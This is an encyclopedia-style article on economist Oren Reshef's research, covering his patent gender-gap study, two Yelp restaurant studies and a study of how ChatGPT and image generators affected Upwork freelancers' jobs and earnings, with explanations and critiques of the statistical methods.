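# Oren Reshef: Research on Online Platforms and Generative AI

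## Education, academic posts and research approach

Oren Reshef is an economist at the Olin Business School of Washington University in St. Louis. He studies inequality, online platforms (services that connect two groups, such as diners and restaurants or clients and freelancers) and, since 2023, generative AI (software that produces text or images on request). *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) is one of the first studies to measure how generative AI affected paid work. It found that freelancers in the most exposed occupations got less work and earned less after ChatGPT and the image generators DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out.

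### Career and collaborators

Reshef earned a BA (2012) and an MA (2014) at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev in Israel. He then earned an MS (2016) and a PhD in business administration (2020) at the University of California, Berkeley's Haas School of Business. His WashU Olin Business School faculty profile, *Oren Reshef*, also lists a 2017 award from Berkeley's Fisher Center for Business Analytics.

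In May 2026 the profile listed Reshef as an assistant professor of strategy and entrepreneurship, and his title has probably not changed since. The university's news site, The Source (2026), listed the promotions that the trustees approved that March, and Reshef was not among those promoted. The September round covered only Arts & Sciences and the medical school, as Niemeyer reported in *Board grants faculty tenure, promotions* (2026).

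In February and November 2025, Oren Reshef's WashU Olin Business School profile listed his interests as the digital economy and platform strategy, innovation, and social inequality. By May 2026, when the freelancer study was almost three years old, "artificial intelligence" had replaced "innovation".

Reshef and his coauthor Xiang Hui won the 2025 Olin Award for that study, according to WashU Olin Business School's *Study of generative AI's impact wins Olin Award* (2025). Only the school's own faculty can enter. Business executives and educators judge the papers on their practical use to managers, and the winners receive $25,000, according to the school's *Olin Award*. The prize therefore reflects the study's relevance to business more than the quality of its statistics.

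Most of his collaborators date from his time at Berkeley. His job-market paper, the research a new PhD shows to hiring departments, was *Smaller Slices of a Growing Pie* (Reshef, 2019), which uses data from the consumer-review website Yelp. In the acknowledgements, he thanked the Berkeley economists Steve Tadelis and John Morgan for their guidance, and he credited the support of Michael Luca, an economist who works on online reviews and ratings, with making the project possible. He also thanked Abhay Aneja and Gauri Subramani, who became his coauthors on patent research.

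Aneja works on law and economics at Berkeley. Subramani, an assistant professor of management at Lehigh University, studies how women fare in entrepreneurship and innovation, especially in the US patent process, as Tatu describes in *Gauri Subramani*. She has worked in both of Reshef's main research settings. Subramani (2025), in *Subramani CV*, lists an economic research internship at Yelp from 2017 to 2023 and two years on detail as an economist at the US Patent and Trademark Office. She finished her PhD at Berkeley in 2021 and has written with Luca on how an online listing affects a business.

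Reshef did the AI work with different coauthors. Hui is a colleague of Reshef's at Olin, in marketing, and the trustees' March 2026 list includes his promotion to associate professor with tenure, effective that July. When presenting the freelancer study, Hui (2024) described his fields as the design of trust mechanisms and the economics of technology. The third author, Luofeng Zhou, is at New York University.

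### Natural experiments and difference-in-differences

When the freelancer study first drew attention, in August 2023, much of the debate about AI and work consisted of forecasts. Reshef told WashU Olin Business School's *Study* (2023) that predicting AI's effects ten years out involved a lot of uncertainty, partly because AI itself could be very different by then. He and his coauthors wanted to see the direct effect "in the very short run". In his other work too, he looks for an event that has already happened and measures the difference between those it affected and those it did not.

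Economists use the term "natural experiment" for an event outside the researcher's control, such as a business deal or a product launch, that affects some people or firms more than others. The researcher then compares the two groups. Unlike in a true experiment, the researcher doesn't assign the groups at random, so they may have already differed before the event.

Difference-in-differences is the standard way to address this. In an invented example, a railway station opens in June in the town of Ashby, and none opens in neighboring Brook. The average Ashby bakery sells 1,000 loaves a week in May and 1,300 in July. The average Brook bakery sells 800 in May and 1,000 in July.

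| | May | July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashby (new station) | 1,000 | 1,300 | +300 |
| Brook (no station) | 800 | 1,000 | +200 |
| Difference between the changes | | | +100 |

Subtracting the increase in Brook's bread sales from Ashby's increase of 300 loaves gives an estimated effect of 100 loaves a week for the station. The subtraction accounts for whatever raised sales in both towns, perhaps summer visitors. Comparing the towns' changes, rather than their July sales alone, accounts for Ashby having sold more bread to begin with.

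The estimate is reliable only if, without the station, Ashby's sales would have risen by the same 200 loaves as Brook's. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. No one can observe whether it holds, because the station did open. If a new school in Ashby would have added 60 loaves anyway, for example, the station's real effect is 40. Researchers can check whether the two towns' sales rose and fell together from January to May. If they did, the assumption is easier to believe, but something else that arrived in June could still distort the estimate.

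Two further complications matter for markets like the ones Reshef studies. First, the researcher has to decide whether the trends are parallel in loaves or in percentages. Brook's sales grew by 25 percent, and if Ashby's had grown at that rate, they would have reached 1,250, which would cut the station's estimated effect to 50 loaves. Second, the station must not affect Brook's sales. If it draws Brook's customers to Ashby, Brook's sales will be lower than they would have been without it, and the subtraction will overstate the station's effect.

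Reshef's job-market paper uses this design to compare cities where a food-delivery partnership added many restaurants to Yelp's ordering service with cities where it added few. The freelancer study uses it to compare occupations more and less exposed to the new AI tools.

### Patent examiners as a natural experiment

His study of patents with Aneja and Subramani has no before and after. It relies on the luck of the draw.

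*Attrition and the Gender Innovation Gap*, a conference draft by Aneja, Reshef and Subramani, asks whether women are less likely than men to continue with a patent application after it is rejected. The US Patent and Trademark Office sends each application to an "art unit", a group that handles one field of technology, and then to a single examiner who reviews it until the process ends. Examiners reject more than 80 percent of applications at first, but these rejections are never final. Applicants can amend their claims or appeal as often as needed, and an application fails only when the applicant gives up, so getting a patent depends partly on persistence.

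In the raw data, women appear more likely than men to abandon a patent application after a first rejection. Solo men and all-male teams abandoned 13.5 percent of their applications after a first rejection, while solo women and all-female teams abandoned 21.9 percent. Among applications that were initially rejected, 62.6 percent of the men's eventually became patents, compared with 49.2 percent of the women's.

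Those figures are inconclusive because the men's and women's applications may have differed in quality, breadth or how much room they left for amendment. Perhaps women dropped out because their rejections were harder to answer. The authors needed rejections that didn't depend on the application itself, and they found them in the way the patent office assigned examiners. Within an art unit, the office assigned examiners according to availability and other internal factors, without first weighing the application's merits, and some examiners are much stricter than others. Two inventors with equally good borderline applications could therefore get different first decisions depending on their examiner.

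Aneja and colleagues gave each examiner a harshness score: the share of all the other applications that the examiner handled in the same art unit and year that got an initial rejection. Leaving out the application in question matters, since otherwise its own quality would leak into the score. They then used harshness as an instrumental variable, a stand-in that shifts the chance of rejection without being tied to the merits of the case. In simplified form the equation is

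Y = β₁R + β₂F + β₃(F × R) + μ + ε

Y records whether the applicant filed an amendment or, in a second version, whether a patent followed. R is the initial rejection as predicted by harshness. F measures the presence of women on the team, μ accounts for differences between art units and years, and ε is the error term. The coefficient of interest, β₃, measures how much more a rejection discourages women than men.

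The data cover 971,547 applications from 2001 to 2012 and about 7,700 examiners. Patent records do not include an inventor's sex, so the authors inferred it from first names, using US Social Security records. They dropped any application with a name that was not at least 90 percent male or 90 percent female, which left 71 percent of the applications.

Examiner harshness tracked actual first rejections almost one for one and had hardly any relation to the rejection rate predicted from an application's visible features. This is good evidence that harsh examiners did not systematically get weaker applications, but weaker evidence that harshness matters only through the first rejection. A harsh examiner may also write more discouraging objections or reject again in the next round, and a second rejection is especially relevant to the results for final patents.

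After an initial rejection, women were 3.3 to 7.3 percentage points less likely than men to continue. The range comes from different ways of defining a female application:

| Definition | Less likely to file an amendment | Less likely to receive a patent |
|---|---|---|
| Share of women on the team | 3.9 points | 7.4 points |
| At least half women | 3.3 points | 5.9 points |
| All women | 7.3 points | 10.4 points |
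| Solo inventors only | 4.5 points | 7.5 points |

The authors concluded from these columns that women's response to the first rejection accounts for 55 to 70 percent of the gender gap in granted patents. For solo inventors, the calculation is 4.5 divided by 7.5, or 60 percent. That figure is better read as a ceiling. It treats every inventor who quits early as a lost patent, but only about 60 percent of initially rejected applications succeed, so some of those who quit would have failed anyway. The gap also covers only people who had already applied. All-male teams and solo men filed roughly 85 percent of the applications in the sample, and greater persistence after rejection would not change that share.

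To explain why women stop sooner, the authors first looked for discrimination. In the raw data, examiners rejected women's applications less often than men's at the first stage, 71.1 against 80.4 percent. Within the same art unit and year, however, all-female teams faced 0.7 percentage points more initial rejections. That difference is too small to explain their 7.2-point shortfall in patents granted. The authors do not rule out discrimination entirely, and the test covers only the first decision.

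They found no consistent difference between men and women in measures of the quality and scope of applications and patents. The main result also held when they controlled for factors such as the number of claims, and when they compared applications from the same inventor. None of this rules out differences missing from the records.

Resources look like a more promising explanation. When an employer backed the application, the gender gap in filing an amendment shrank by about 5 points and the gap in patents by 5.7. The gap was also smaller when applicants had a lawyer or a highly ranked law firm, and in states and industries where women's pay was closer to men's, but it never disappeared. Unlike strict examiners, employers and good lawyers were not assigned at random, so women who had that backing may differ from women who didn't in other ways that affect persistence. Aneja and colleagues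 call this evidence suggestive, which seems right. They did not test whether attitudes to risk or competition play a part.

The main estimate is also limited to borderline applications, those whose first decision depends on the examiner. Excellent applications succeed and hopeless ones fail whichever examiner they get, so they provide no evidence about the effect of rejection. The patent office also stopped assigning examiners at random in 2019. This doesn't affect the study's data, which end in 2012, but it would complicate repeating the study on recent applications.

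The *Review of Economics and Statistics* accepted the paper under the title *Attrition and the Gender Patenting Gap*. The revision lowered the estimated gap in continuing to 3.7 to 6.9 points, but still found that it accounts for over half of the difference in issued patents, as Miller reported in *The power of persistence* (2024). Reshef told Miller that equalizing access to resources and information "may help reduce gender gaps in patenting". The patent office already offers free legal representation to inventors who have neither an employer nor an attorney. Following the women who use it would test that idea more directly than comparing inventors who found their own lawyers with those who did not.

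## Two studies of restaurants on Yelp

Unlike the patent study, Reshef's two restaurant studies each compare results before and after a change Yelp made. In 2018 Yelp formed a partnership that brought thousands of new restaurants onto its ordering service, and in 2020 it introduced a label that helped customers find Black-owned businesses.

### How new sellers can help existing ones

A new seller on a platform can take customers from incumbents, the sellers already there, but it may also attract new buyers. Someone who wouldn't open an account to choose among three restaurants might open one to choose among thirty. Economists call this an indirect network effect, in which one group on a platform benefits when the other grows. Reshef wanted to know whether incumbents gain more from this effect than they lose to the extra competition.

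His 2019 draft starts from a simple model. Each diner wants one meal. Joining the platform has a one-time cost, c, which varies from person to person and may be no more than the hassle of setting up an account. Before joining, diners know how many restaurants the platform has and how good they are overall, but not which meal they will like best. They join if the expected value of the best meal on the platform exceeds the value of eating elsewhere, ω, plus the cost of joining:

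E[max u] > ω + c

A restaurant's profit then depends on three things:

profit = (share of diners who join) × (profit per meal) × (chance that a diner picks this restaurant)

When more restaurants enter, the best available meal is likely to be better, so more diners join. Each restaurant also has more rivals, so a diner is less likely to choose it. Either effect could be larger, but the model predicts that entry will be better for good restaurants than for weak ones. Both benefit from the additional diners, but a good restaurant loses less of its share because even several mediocre newcomers will take few of its customers. A single excellent newcomer can take many customers from a weak restaurant.

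In an invented example, ten restaurants, five good and five weak, split 1,000 orders a week. Several new restaurants then join, and total orders rise to 1,400.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each good restaurant | 12% of 1,000 = 120 | 10% of 1,400 = 140 | +20 |
| Each weak restaurant | 8% of 1,000 = 80 | 5% of 1,400 = 70 | −10 |
| Average of the ten | 100 | 105 | +5 |

All ten restaurants have a smaller share of orders than before. The average restaurant still gains because total orders grew by 40 percent, but the weak ones lost so much of their share that they now get fewer orders.

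### The Grubhub partnership

Restaurants tend to join a platform where they expect business to be good, so simply comparing cities that gained many restaurants with cities that gained few would be misleading. The Grubhub deal avoided much of this problem because it added restaurants automatically. Yelp's ordering service lists restaurants through delivery companies that have agreements with Yelp. In February 2018 Grubhub, then the largest food-delivery company in the United States, became one of them, and all its restaurants appeared on the service. Within weeks the number of restaurants rose from under 60,000 to over 80,000, according to *Expanding markets* (2024), the American Economic Association's summary of the published article.

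The increase in each city depended on how many restaurants Grubhub already had there that Yelp's service lacked. Berkeley, California, gained many restaurants, while neighboring Richmond gained hardly any and the median city gained none. Reshef divided the number of restaurants added by the total number in the city, and used difference-in-differences to compare cities where this ratio was high with cities where it was low or zero.

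The introduction to the 2019 draft describes almost 50,000 incumbent restaurants in almost 4,000 municipalities. The online appendix to the article that Reshef published in 2023 gives 56,493 incumbents and 3,956 cities. The main results barely changed between the two versions:

| Effect of entry | 2019 draft | Published article |
|---|---|---|
| Weekly users of the service | +36.4% | +36.4% |
| Total revenue on the service | +58.7% | +58.7% |
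| Average incumbent's revenue | +4.5% | up to +4.5% |
| High-rated incumbents' revenue | +9.8% to +15.8% | up to +15.8% |
| Low-rated incumbents' revenue | down by up to 9.2% | down by up to 9.2% |

The increase in users is direct evidence of an indirect network effect. The share of restaurants on the service had grown by about 85 percent on average in the affected cities, so a 10 percent increase in restaurants brought in roughly 4 percent more users. The two forces almost canceled out for incumbents, whose average number of orders hardly changed and whose revenue rose only slightly.

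The average hides a split by quality, which Reshef measured by a restaurant's Yelp rating just before the partnership, relative to others in its city. Good restaurants gained and weak ones lost, as the model predicted. (Reshef and his coauthors later found no such protection for highly rated freelancers after ChatGPT came out.)

The gains are better established than the losses. When Reshef dropped the cities with the most and the fewest restaurants on the service, high-rated restaurants still earned 8 to 9 percent more. The estimated loss for low-rated ones shrank to 4 to 5 percent and was no longer statistically significant at the 5 percent level. The fall in their number of orders was more consistent across such checks than the fall in their revenue. The published abstract, in which Reshef describes low-quality firms as doing "unambiguously worse", therefore slightly overstates the evidence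 on revenue.

Grubhub had not chosen its cities at random, and the affected cities were larger on average. But orders and revenue had followed similar trends in both groups of cities during the year before the deal. Reshef also found no change in the number, reviews or average ratings of restaurants outside the ordering service. These restaurants should have done better too if Grubhub had simply been strong in cities where eating out was about to boom.

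Spillovers between neighboring cities were probably small. Most deliveries stayed within one city, and the results were similar when he compared whole counties.

A secondary finding in Reshef's 2019 draft was that incumbents lost more, by up to 6.4 percent of revenue, when the newcomers served the same kind of food. The published appendix reports an effect of the same size in the opposite direction. Both results are possible in theory, since new pizzerias compete with an old one but may also attract people who want pizza. Neither estimate was precise, so the draft's conclusion that being different protects a restaurant is not well supported.

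### How restaurants responded, and when entry starts to hurt

Because good restaurants gained and weak ones lost, a high rating became more valuable. Incumbents' average ratings in affected cities then rose by roughly 1 percent more than elsewhere, which Reshef associated with about 3 percent more revenue. He found no sign that reviewers had become more lenient. Still, the median restaurant got no reviews in a typical week, so the higher ratings are weak evidence that the food or service improved. Diners were also buying more from the better restaurants, which raised the average quality of what they ate. Reshef told the American Economic Association that making a platform larger also makes it better, on average.

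He found no clear effect on prices. Fewer than a fifth of menu items changed price in two years, so there was little change to detect.

In the 2019 draft, Reshef found that high-rated restaurants in affected cities spent 3.4 to 8.1 percent less on Yelp advertising, while low-rated ones showed no consistent change. One possible reason is limited capacity, since a restaurant whose kitchen is already busy gains little by paying for more customers.

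The same draft includes a simulation of what would happen if the platform kept growing. Each new restaurant attracts fewer additional diners than the one before, but it competes with all the others just as much, so at some point further entry hurts even good restaurants. Reshef fitted a more detailed version of his model to the data and let the share of a city's restaurants on the platform rise from 1 to 100 percent. Sales peaked at these points:

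| Restaurants, by rating | Share of the city's restaurants on the platform when sales peak |
|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | Sales fall from the start |
| Second fifth | 3% |
| Middle fifth | 11% |
| Fourth fifth | 14% |
| Highest fifth | 46% |

The simulation closely matched the gains and losses he observed after the Grubhub deal. However, this tests the model only for small platforms, because even after the deal the ordering service included just 4 to 5 percent of the restaurants in an average city. A figure such as 46 percent depends on assumptions about diners who are not in the data. The finding that better restaurants can withstand more competition is more believable than the exact percentages. Neither the simulation nor the advertising result appears in the published article's online appendix.

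A larger gap in the study is that Reshef could see only what restaurants earned through Yelp. If regular customers switched from phoning in their orders to placing them on Yelp, a restaurant's Yelp revenue would rise even if its total revenue didn't. He looked for signs of this in Yelp's search records. People who already know where they want to eat should search less, but first-time customers in the affected cities spent 35 to 50 percent longer on the platform before ordering, and they were no less likely to search for something generic such as "Thai food". These results fit new business better than switching, but they don't measure total revenue.

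The effect on a restaurant's overall prospects matters because delivery platforms have since spread so widely. Platform Papers' *When Delivery Comes to Town* describes how more US restaurants closed and their markets became more concentrated as delivery platforms arrived. It covers the arrival of platforms rather than of new competitors on one platform, but it does suggest that restaurants' sales on a platform can grow while the market outside it gets harder.

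### The "Black-owned" label

Yelp's customers got more restaurants to choose from in the Grubhub study and a new piece of information about restaurants already there in the label study.

Labeling restaurants as Black-owned could easily have hurt them, because earlier research had found that sellers often suffer discrimination when a platform reveals their race. Luca had coauthored an experiment on discrimination against Black users of Airbnb. In WashU's *Research reveals corporate strategy to support Black-owned businesses, avoid backlash* (2025), Reshef mentioned Airbnb and eBay and said he and his coauthors were worried that "the same thing would happen on Yelp". *The Benefits of Revealing Race* (Aneja, Luca and Reshef, 2025), published in the *American Economic Review*, instead reported that customers paid more attention to labeled restaurants and bought more from them.

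Yelp introduced the label in June 2020, during the protests over the killing of George Floyd, and let users search for Black-owned businesses. A restaurant's owner could claim the label, or Yelp would add the restaurant to the results once at least two reviews had mentioned that it was Black-owned. Each method accounted for about half the restaurants in the study. Yelp did not check the owner's race in either case.

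The detailed results are in the working paper by Aneja, Luca and Reshef (2023), which has the same title. They compared 1,288 labeled restaurants with 26,546 unlabeled ones in seven large metropolitan areas, from April 2019 to August 2021. They matched restaurants in the same zip code that had similar ratings and similar earlier trends in calls and orders. Matched restaurants also had the same delivery and franchise status. They then measured how much more each labeled restaurant's results changed after it got the label than those of the matched unlabeled restaurants.

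| Weekly measure | Average | Effect of the label | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views of the Yelp page | 37.5 | +25.3 | 67% |
| Visits to the restaurant's website via Yelp | 2.28 | +3.89 | 171% |
| Calls via Yelp | 0.80 | +1.65 | 206% |
| Orders via Yelp | 1.26 | +0.68 | 54% |
| Revenue via Yelp | $37.90 | +$20.10 | 53% |
| Visits in person | 30 to 32 | +3.1 to +3.6 | 10 to 11% |

The percentages are large partly because the averages are small. Twenty dollars a week makes little difference to a restaurant. The estimate for visits, based on smartphone locations, is probably the best guide to the effect on the whole business, although the authors could match only about a third of their restaurants to the location data.

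Yelp did not allow Reshef to publish dollar amounts in the Grubhub study, but these averages allow a rough estimate. If restaurants in that study took in about as much through the same service, a 15.8 percent increase was worth around $6 a week.

The 67 percent increase in page views, which WashU used as its headline result, depends heavily on the baseline. It is measured against the average for the matched sample, in which most restaurants are not Black-owned. When Aneja and colleagues analyzed only Black-owned restaurants, the label added 24 views a week, about as many as in the matched sample, but the average was 146, so the increase was only 16 percent. The increases in orders and revenue depend less on the baseline and were still about 60 percent of the average in that group.

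### Was it the label or the moment?

Many Americans were looking for ways to support Black-owned businesses in the summer of 2020, so labeled restaurants might have gained customers even without the Yelp label. The comparison among Black-owned restaurants best addresses this concern. All of them could benefit from the broader support, but those with the label did better than those without it, including those that got it later.

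Owners may also have claimed the label just when business was about to improve. But restaurants that got it through their reviews, without the owner asking, gained about $27 a week in revenue, compared with $25 for those whose owners claimed it. This reduces the concern but doesn't remove it, because reviewers may start to mention ownership when interest in a restaurant is already growing.

It is harder to tell whether the label would work at another time. Restaurants that got it at least six weeks after the launch gained more page views than the full group, but their revenue rose by about 34 percent rather than 53. Some of these restaurants joined in the summer of 2020 and others much later. Nearly 10 percent of labeled businesses joined more than a year after the launch, and WashU reported similar gains in customer engagement for them. A "Latinx-owned" label that Yelp introduced that September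 raised page views by about 60 percent and revenue by 27 percent.

Another company, the online furniture store Wayfair, introduced a label for Black-owned suppliers in February 2023. Visits to those suppliers' product pages rose by more than half. WashU also reported an increase in revenue, but with only 21 labeled suppliers, the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. In all of this later evidence, the estimated percentage increase was larger for attention than for sales.

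Labeled restaurants may also have taken customers from unlabeled ones nearby, which would make the effect look too large. There were about twenty unlabeled restaurants for each labeled one, so each probably lost few customers. But the study does not show how much of the extra spending was diverted from other restaurants, including Black-owned restaurants without the label.

### Which customers responded

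The gains came mostly from White customers in Democratic-leaning places. In counties where most voters had chosen the Democratic presidential candidate in 2016, the label raised weekly revenue by about $29. In other counties, the estimate was $5 and not statistically significant. The difference was smaller between zip codes, with estimates of $29 in the more Democratic ones and $16 in the less Democratic ones. Page views rose more in the less Democratic zip codes.

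Aneja and colleagues measured racial bias with the Implicit Association Test, which times how quickly people sort Black and White faces together with good and bad words. The label raised calls and revenue less in zip codes with higher average bias scores, and they found no significant backlash there. This evidence is weaker than the voting results. The scores come from people who chose to take the test online, and areas with more Black residents had much lower scores, which makes it hard to separate the effect of bias from that of a neighborhood's racial makeup. The authors adjusted for the share of Black residents, but its correlation with bias scores is so strong (−0.86) that little independent variation remains.

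To find out who the new customers were, they collected more than a million reviewers' profile photos and used facial-recognition software to estimate each person's race. In one version of the analysis, after a restaurant got the label, the rate of reviews rose by 62 percent among White users and 31 percent among Black users. In a second version, only the increase among White users was statistically significant. Black customers may already have known which restaurants were Black-owned.

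Restaurants with above-median ratings gained 42 more page views a week than those below the median. As in the Grubhub study, restaurants that already had good reviews benefited most from a change that brought in more customers.

New customers may also judge a restaurant differently. Bui and Moy (2025) studied Detroit, which was not among the seven areas, in *Detroit Restaurants Identified as 'Black-owned' on Yelp Saw a Slight Drop*. They found that reviewers who showed that they knew a restaurant was Black-owned gave it 3.03 stars on average, compared with 3.78 from other reviewers. Bui and Moy concluded that the label caused ratings to drop. The gap alone doesn't establish this, because people who mention the owner's race may differ from other reviewers in other ways. Aneja and colleagues tested for a change in ratings after restaurants got the label and found no significant one.

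Reshef attributes the lack of backlash to customers opting in. People who wanted to support Black-owned restaurants could search for them, and everyone else could use Yelp as before. The authors used a simple model to show that such a label can help sellers even if the average customer is biased against them, because the customers who use it are sympathetic. The explanation is plausible, but the study could not test it, since Yelp tried only one design. Customers could also see the label without searching for it, because it appeared on a restaurant's page once the owner had claimed it. D-Mars' *Identifying Brands as Black-Owned can Pay off for Businesses* lists which designs work best in the long run as an open question.

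### Yelp's role in the research

Yelp supplied the main data for both studies. Reshef stated that his right to publish the Grubhub study did not depend on its results, though he had to report percentage changes instead of order numbers or revenue. The label study covered the seven metropolitan areas for which Yelp was willing to share data.

The label study's working paper also discloses consulting work for technology companies, "including Yelp". The disclosure is unsigned and in the first person, but it is apparently Luca's, because he was the only one of the three with a position at the National Bureau of Economic Research, which issued the paper. In the 2020 draft of the Grubhub study, Reshef drew on "my experience at Yelp" to argue that the company's managers did not treat the two groups of cities differently.

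There is no sign that Yelp shaped the two studies' findings, but both sets reflect well on the company, and other researchers would need its data to repeat the analyses in full. Evidence from other sources, such as the smartphone locations, is therefore especially important. Aneja and colleagues also cite a separate study of the label by Mitkina and two coauthors, who likewise found that it increased customer visits.

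## The Upwork study of freelancers after ChatGPT and image generators

Upwork is one of the world's largest online markets for freelance work. Freelancers' work histories there are largely public, whereas Reshef needed Yelp's cooperation for the restaurant studies. Hui, Reshef and Zhou collected the histories in April 2023, within five months of ChatGPT's release. Their working paper is dated July 31, 2023, and the journal *Organization Science* published the article in November 2024.

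Hui told WashU Olin Business School that ChatGPT was "like a bomb going off" because it made everyone aware of AI. In 2019, he and the economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Meng Liu had found that machine translation on eBay increased international trade for small businesses. The freelancer paper cites this finding as an example of how a technology that may lower translators' earnings can create business for others. The authors expected losses for freelancers and wanted to know how large they were.

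They chose freelancers because AI should affect short contracts first. An ordinary job combines many tasks, such as answering email, attending meetings and managing people, and the AI of the time could do only some of them. Employment contracts also adjust slowly, so early use of AI might not appear in conventional employment statistics, according to Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*. On Upwork, a client posts a single task, such as editing a report, and hires a freelancer who applies or is invited. A client who finds that ChatGPT can do the editing doesn't post the next job.

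### Whom the authors compared

The authors found 568,647 searchable profiles on Upwork, which sorts freelancers into 215 occupations. They kept only freelancers who worked in a single occupation and had completed at least one job between January 2022 and April 2023. Because some freelancers invent jobs to build a work history, they also dropped anyone whose first job paid less than 5 percent or more than 500 percent of the average for that person's first five jobs. This left 79,322 freelancers for the ChatGPT analysis and about 81,000 for the analysis of image generators.

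Most of the freelancers in the study got little work through Upwork. The average freelancer in the ChatGPT sample earned $181 a month and started a new job in 18 percent of months. The many months with no job make the results harder to interpret.

For ChatGPT, the affected group was freelancers in writing, proofreading and copyediting, and the comparison group was freelancers in less affected occupations. Earlier research by Eloundou and colleagues had consistently ranked writing among the five occupations most exposed to the technology. People also searched Google for "GPT writing" far more often than for "GPT" with any other field on Upwork.

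For the image generators, the affected group was freelancers in design, image editing and art. DALL-E 2 came out in April 2022 and Midjourney in July, and the authors counted the months after April as the period of exposure. This comparison is cleaner than the ChatGPT one in one respect, because ChatGPT may have affected almost every occupation on Upwork to some extent, whereas image generators are of little use in fields such as accounting.

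### The equation and the main results

The study uses difference-in-differences, with this main equation:

Yᵢₜ = β(Postₜ × Tᵢ) + Xᵢₜ + αᵢ + δₜ + εᵢₜ

- Yᵢₜ is the number of jobs that freelancer i started in month t, or the earnings from them.
- Postₜ is 1 in the months after the AI tool's release and 0 before.
- Tᵢ is 1 if the freelancer works in an affected occupation and 0 otherwise.
- Xᵢₜ stands for control variables that change over time: the freelancer's average feedback score, past monthly income and number of jobs completed.
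- αᵢ accounts for lasting differences between freelancers, such as talent.
- δₜ accounts for anything that affects all freelancers in a given month, such as a holiday.
- εᵢₜ is the error term.

Postₜ × Tᵢ equals 1 only for affected freelancers after the release, so β estimates how much their work changed relative to everyone else's. Hui and colleagues read most of their estimates as percentages:

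| Change after release | ChatGPT | Image generators |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs per month | −2.0% (0.4) | −2.1% (0.5) |
| Earnings per month | −5.2% (1.6) | −5.2% (1.9) |
| Chance of starting any job in a month | −1.2 points (0.2) | −1.4 points (0.3) |
| Jobs, in months with work | −4.7% (1.1) | −1.8% (0.9) |
| Earnings, in months with work | −5.1% (3.3) | −2.8% (1.9) |

The numbers in parentheses are standard errors, which measure uncertainty. An estimate is statistically significant at the 5 percent level if it is at least about twice its standard error. The falls in jobs and total earnings meet that test, but the falls in earnings among freelancers who still had work do not.

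The authors describe the 1.2 percentage-point fall in the chance of getting a job as a drop of roughly 10 percent. Relative to the sample average of 18 percent, the drop is closer to 7 percent, although writers may have started below that average.

Before each release, work in the affected and unaffected occupations followed similar trends. Afterwards, the gap between them widened over several months, which one would expect as more clients tried the tools.

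The near-identical results for the two kinds of AI appeared only in the revised paper. In the 2023 working paper by Hui and colleagues, image generators reduced jobs by 3.7 percent and earnings by 9.4 percent. The revised analysis used about 1.5 million monthly observations instead of 2.3 million. The losses in both tests matter more than the close match, because the tests cover different workers and dates. An unrelated slump in demand for writers could explain only one of the results.

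### How well the estimates hold up

Hui and colleagues repeated the analysis in several ways:

| Version | Jobs, ChatGPT | Earnings, ChatGPT | Jobs, image tools | Earnings, image tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | −2.0% (0.4) | −5.2% (1.6) | −2.1% (0.5) | −5.2% (1.9) |
| No control variables | −1.5% (0.6) | −3.5% (2.3) | −3.2% (0.6) | −2.2% (2.4) |
| Matched freelancers | −2.2% (0.4) | −7.4% (1.5) | −1.9% (0.4) | −4.8% (1.5) |
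| Compared with a year earlier | −1.5% (0.4) | −9.5% (1.8) | −4.3% (0.5) | −17.0% (2.0) |

The falls in jobs are statistically significant in every version, but neither fall in earnings is significant without control variables. The authors describe the estimates without controls as largely the same size but somewhat noisier. This understates the change, because the ChatGPT estimate shrinks by a third and the image estimate by more than half.

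The version without controls deserves some weight because AI can change two of the controls, past income and the number of jobs completed. A writer who lost work to AI in January has a lower past income in February, so adjusting for past income may distort the estimate of AI's effect. The earnings result is therefore less secure than the jobs result.

For the matched version, the authors compared freelancers with similar past work, income, education, badges, success rates and hourly rates. This helps if the affected occupations had different kinds of freelancers. But the authors saw badges, success rates and hourly rates only in April 2023, after the tools had come out, so they could not match entirely on what freelancers were like beforehand. Matching also can't rule out a change in demand for writing unrelated to AI.

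The last version accounts for seasonal patterns by comparing affected freelancers with themselves in the same months a year earlier. It produces the largest falls in earnings, but it leaves out the other occupations, so if business on Upwork was worse for everyone in the later year, the estimated effect of AI would include that decline. In this version, writers' chance of starting any job also hardly changed after ChatGPT (−0.3 points, with a standard error of 0.3). The year-earlier comparison is useful evidence against a purely seasonal explanation, but it gives a poor estimate of the size of the effect.

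### Why the percentages are uncertain

Economists often analyze the logarithm of earnings, because a change of 0.05 in a logarithm is a change of about 5 percent. But zero has no logarithm, and most freelancers earned nothing from new jobs in most months. The authors therefore used the inverse hyperbolic sine, which works at zero and otherwise behaves much like a logarithm:

asinh(y) = ln(y + √(y² + 1))

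Many economists adopted this formula in the belief that they could still read the results as percentages, as David McKenzie recounts in the World Bank's *Interpreting treatment effects on an inverse hyperbolic sine outcome variable and alternatives*. That works for someone whose earnings rise from $100 to $110. It fails for someone who goes from nothing to $100, since no percentage describes that change. The formula still assigns it a number, and the number depends on whether the researcher counts in dollars or cents:

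| Change in monthly earnings | Change in asinh, counting in dollars | Change in asinh, counting in cents |
|---|---|---|
| $100 to $110 | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| $0 to $100 | 5.3 | 9.9 |

Chen and Roth (2022), in *Logs with zeros?*, proved that when a treatment changes how many people have an outcome of zero, a researcher can get an effect of any size by changing the units. They also showed that multiplying the units by a large number, a, changes the estimate by roughly ln(a) times the treatment's effect on the chance of an outcome above zero.

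For writers after ChatGPT, that chance fell by 0.012. Switching from dollars to cents multiplies the units by 100, so the earnings estimate would change by about

ln(100) × (−0.012) = 4.6 × (−0.012) = −0.055

Changing the unit would move the estimate from −0.052 to about −0.107, so the same earnings would show a loss of nearly 11 percent instead of 5. This problem is common. When Chen and Roth made the same change in ten articles from the *American Economic Review*, the estimate more than doubled in five of them. The freelancer result would be negative in any unit because fewer writers found work, but the 5.2 percent figure depends partly on counting in dollars.

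For the number of jobs, Hui and colleagues also reported a Poisson regression, a method that handles zeros without this problem and gives a true percentage change in the average. The estimate for ChatGPT was −0.154, with a standard error of 0.060. Converting it gives

e^(−0.154) − 1 = −0.14

That is a fall of 14 percent, seven times the headline figure of 2 percent. The estimate is imprecise, and the data are compatible with a fall of anywhere from about 4 to 24 percent. The paper mentions an adjustment for differences between freelancers but not for differences between months. If the estimate has no monthly adjustment, a general slowdown on Upwork could have made the fall look larger.

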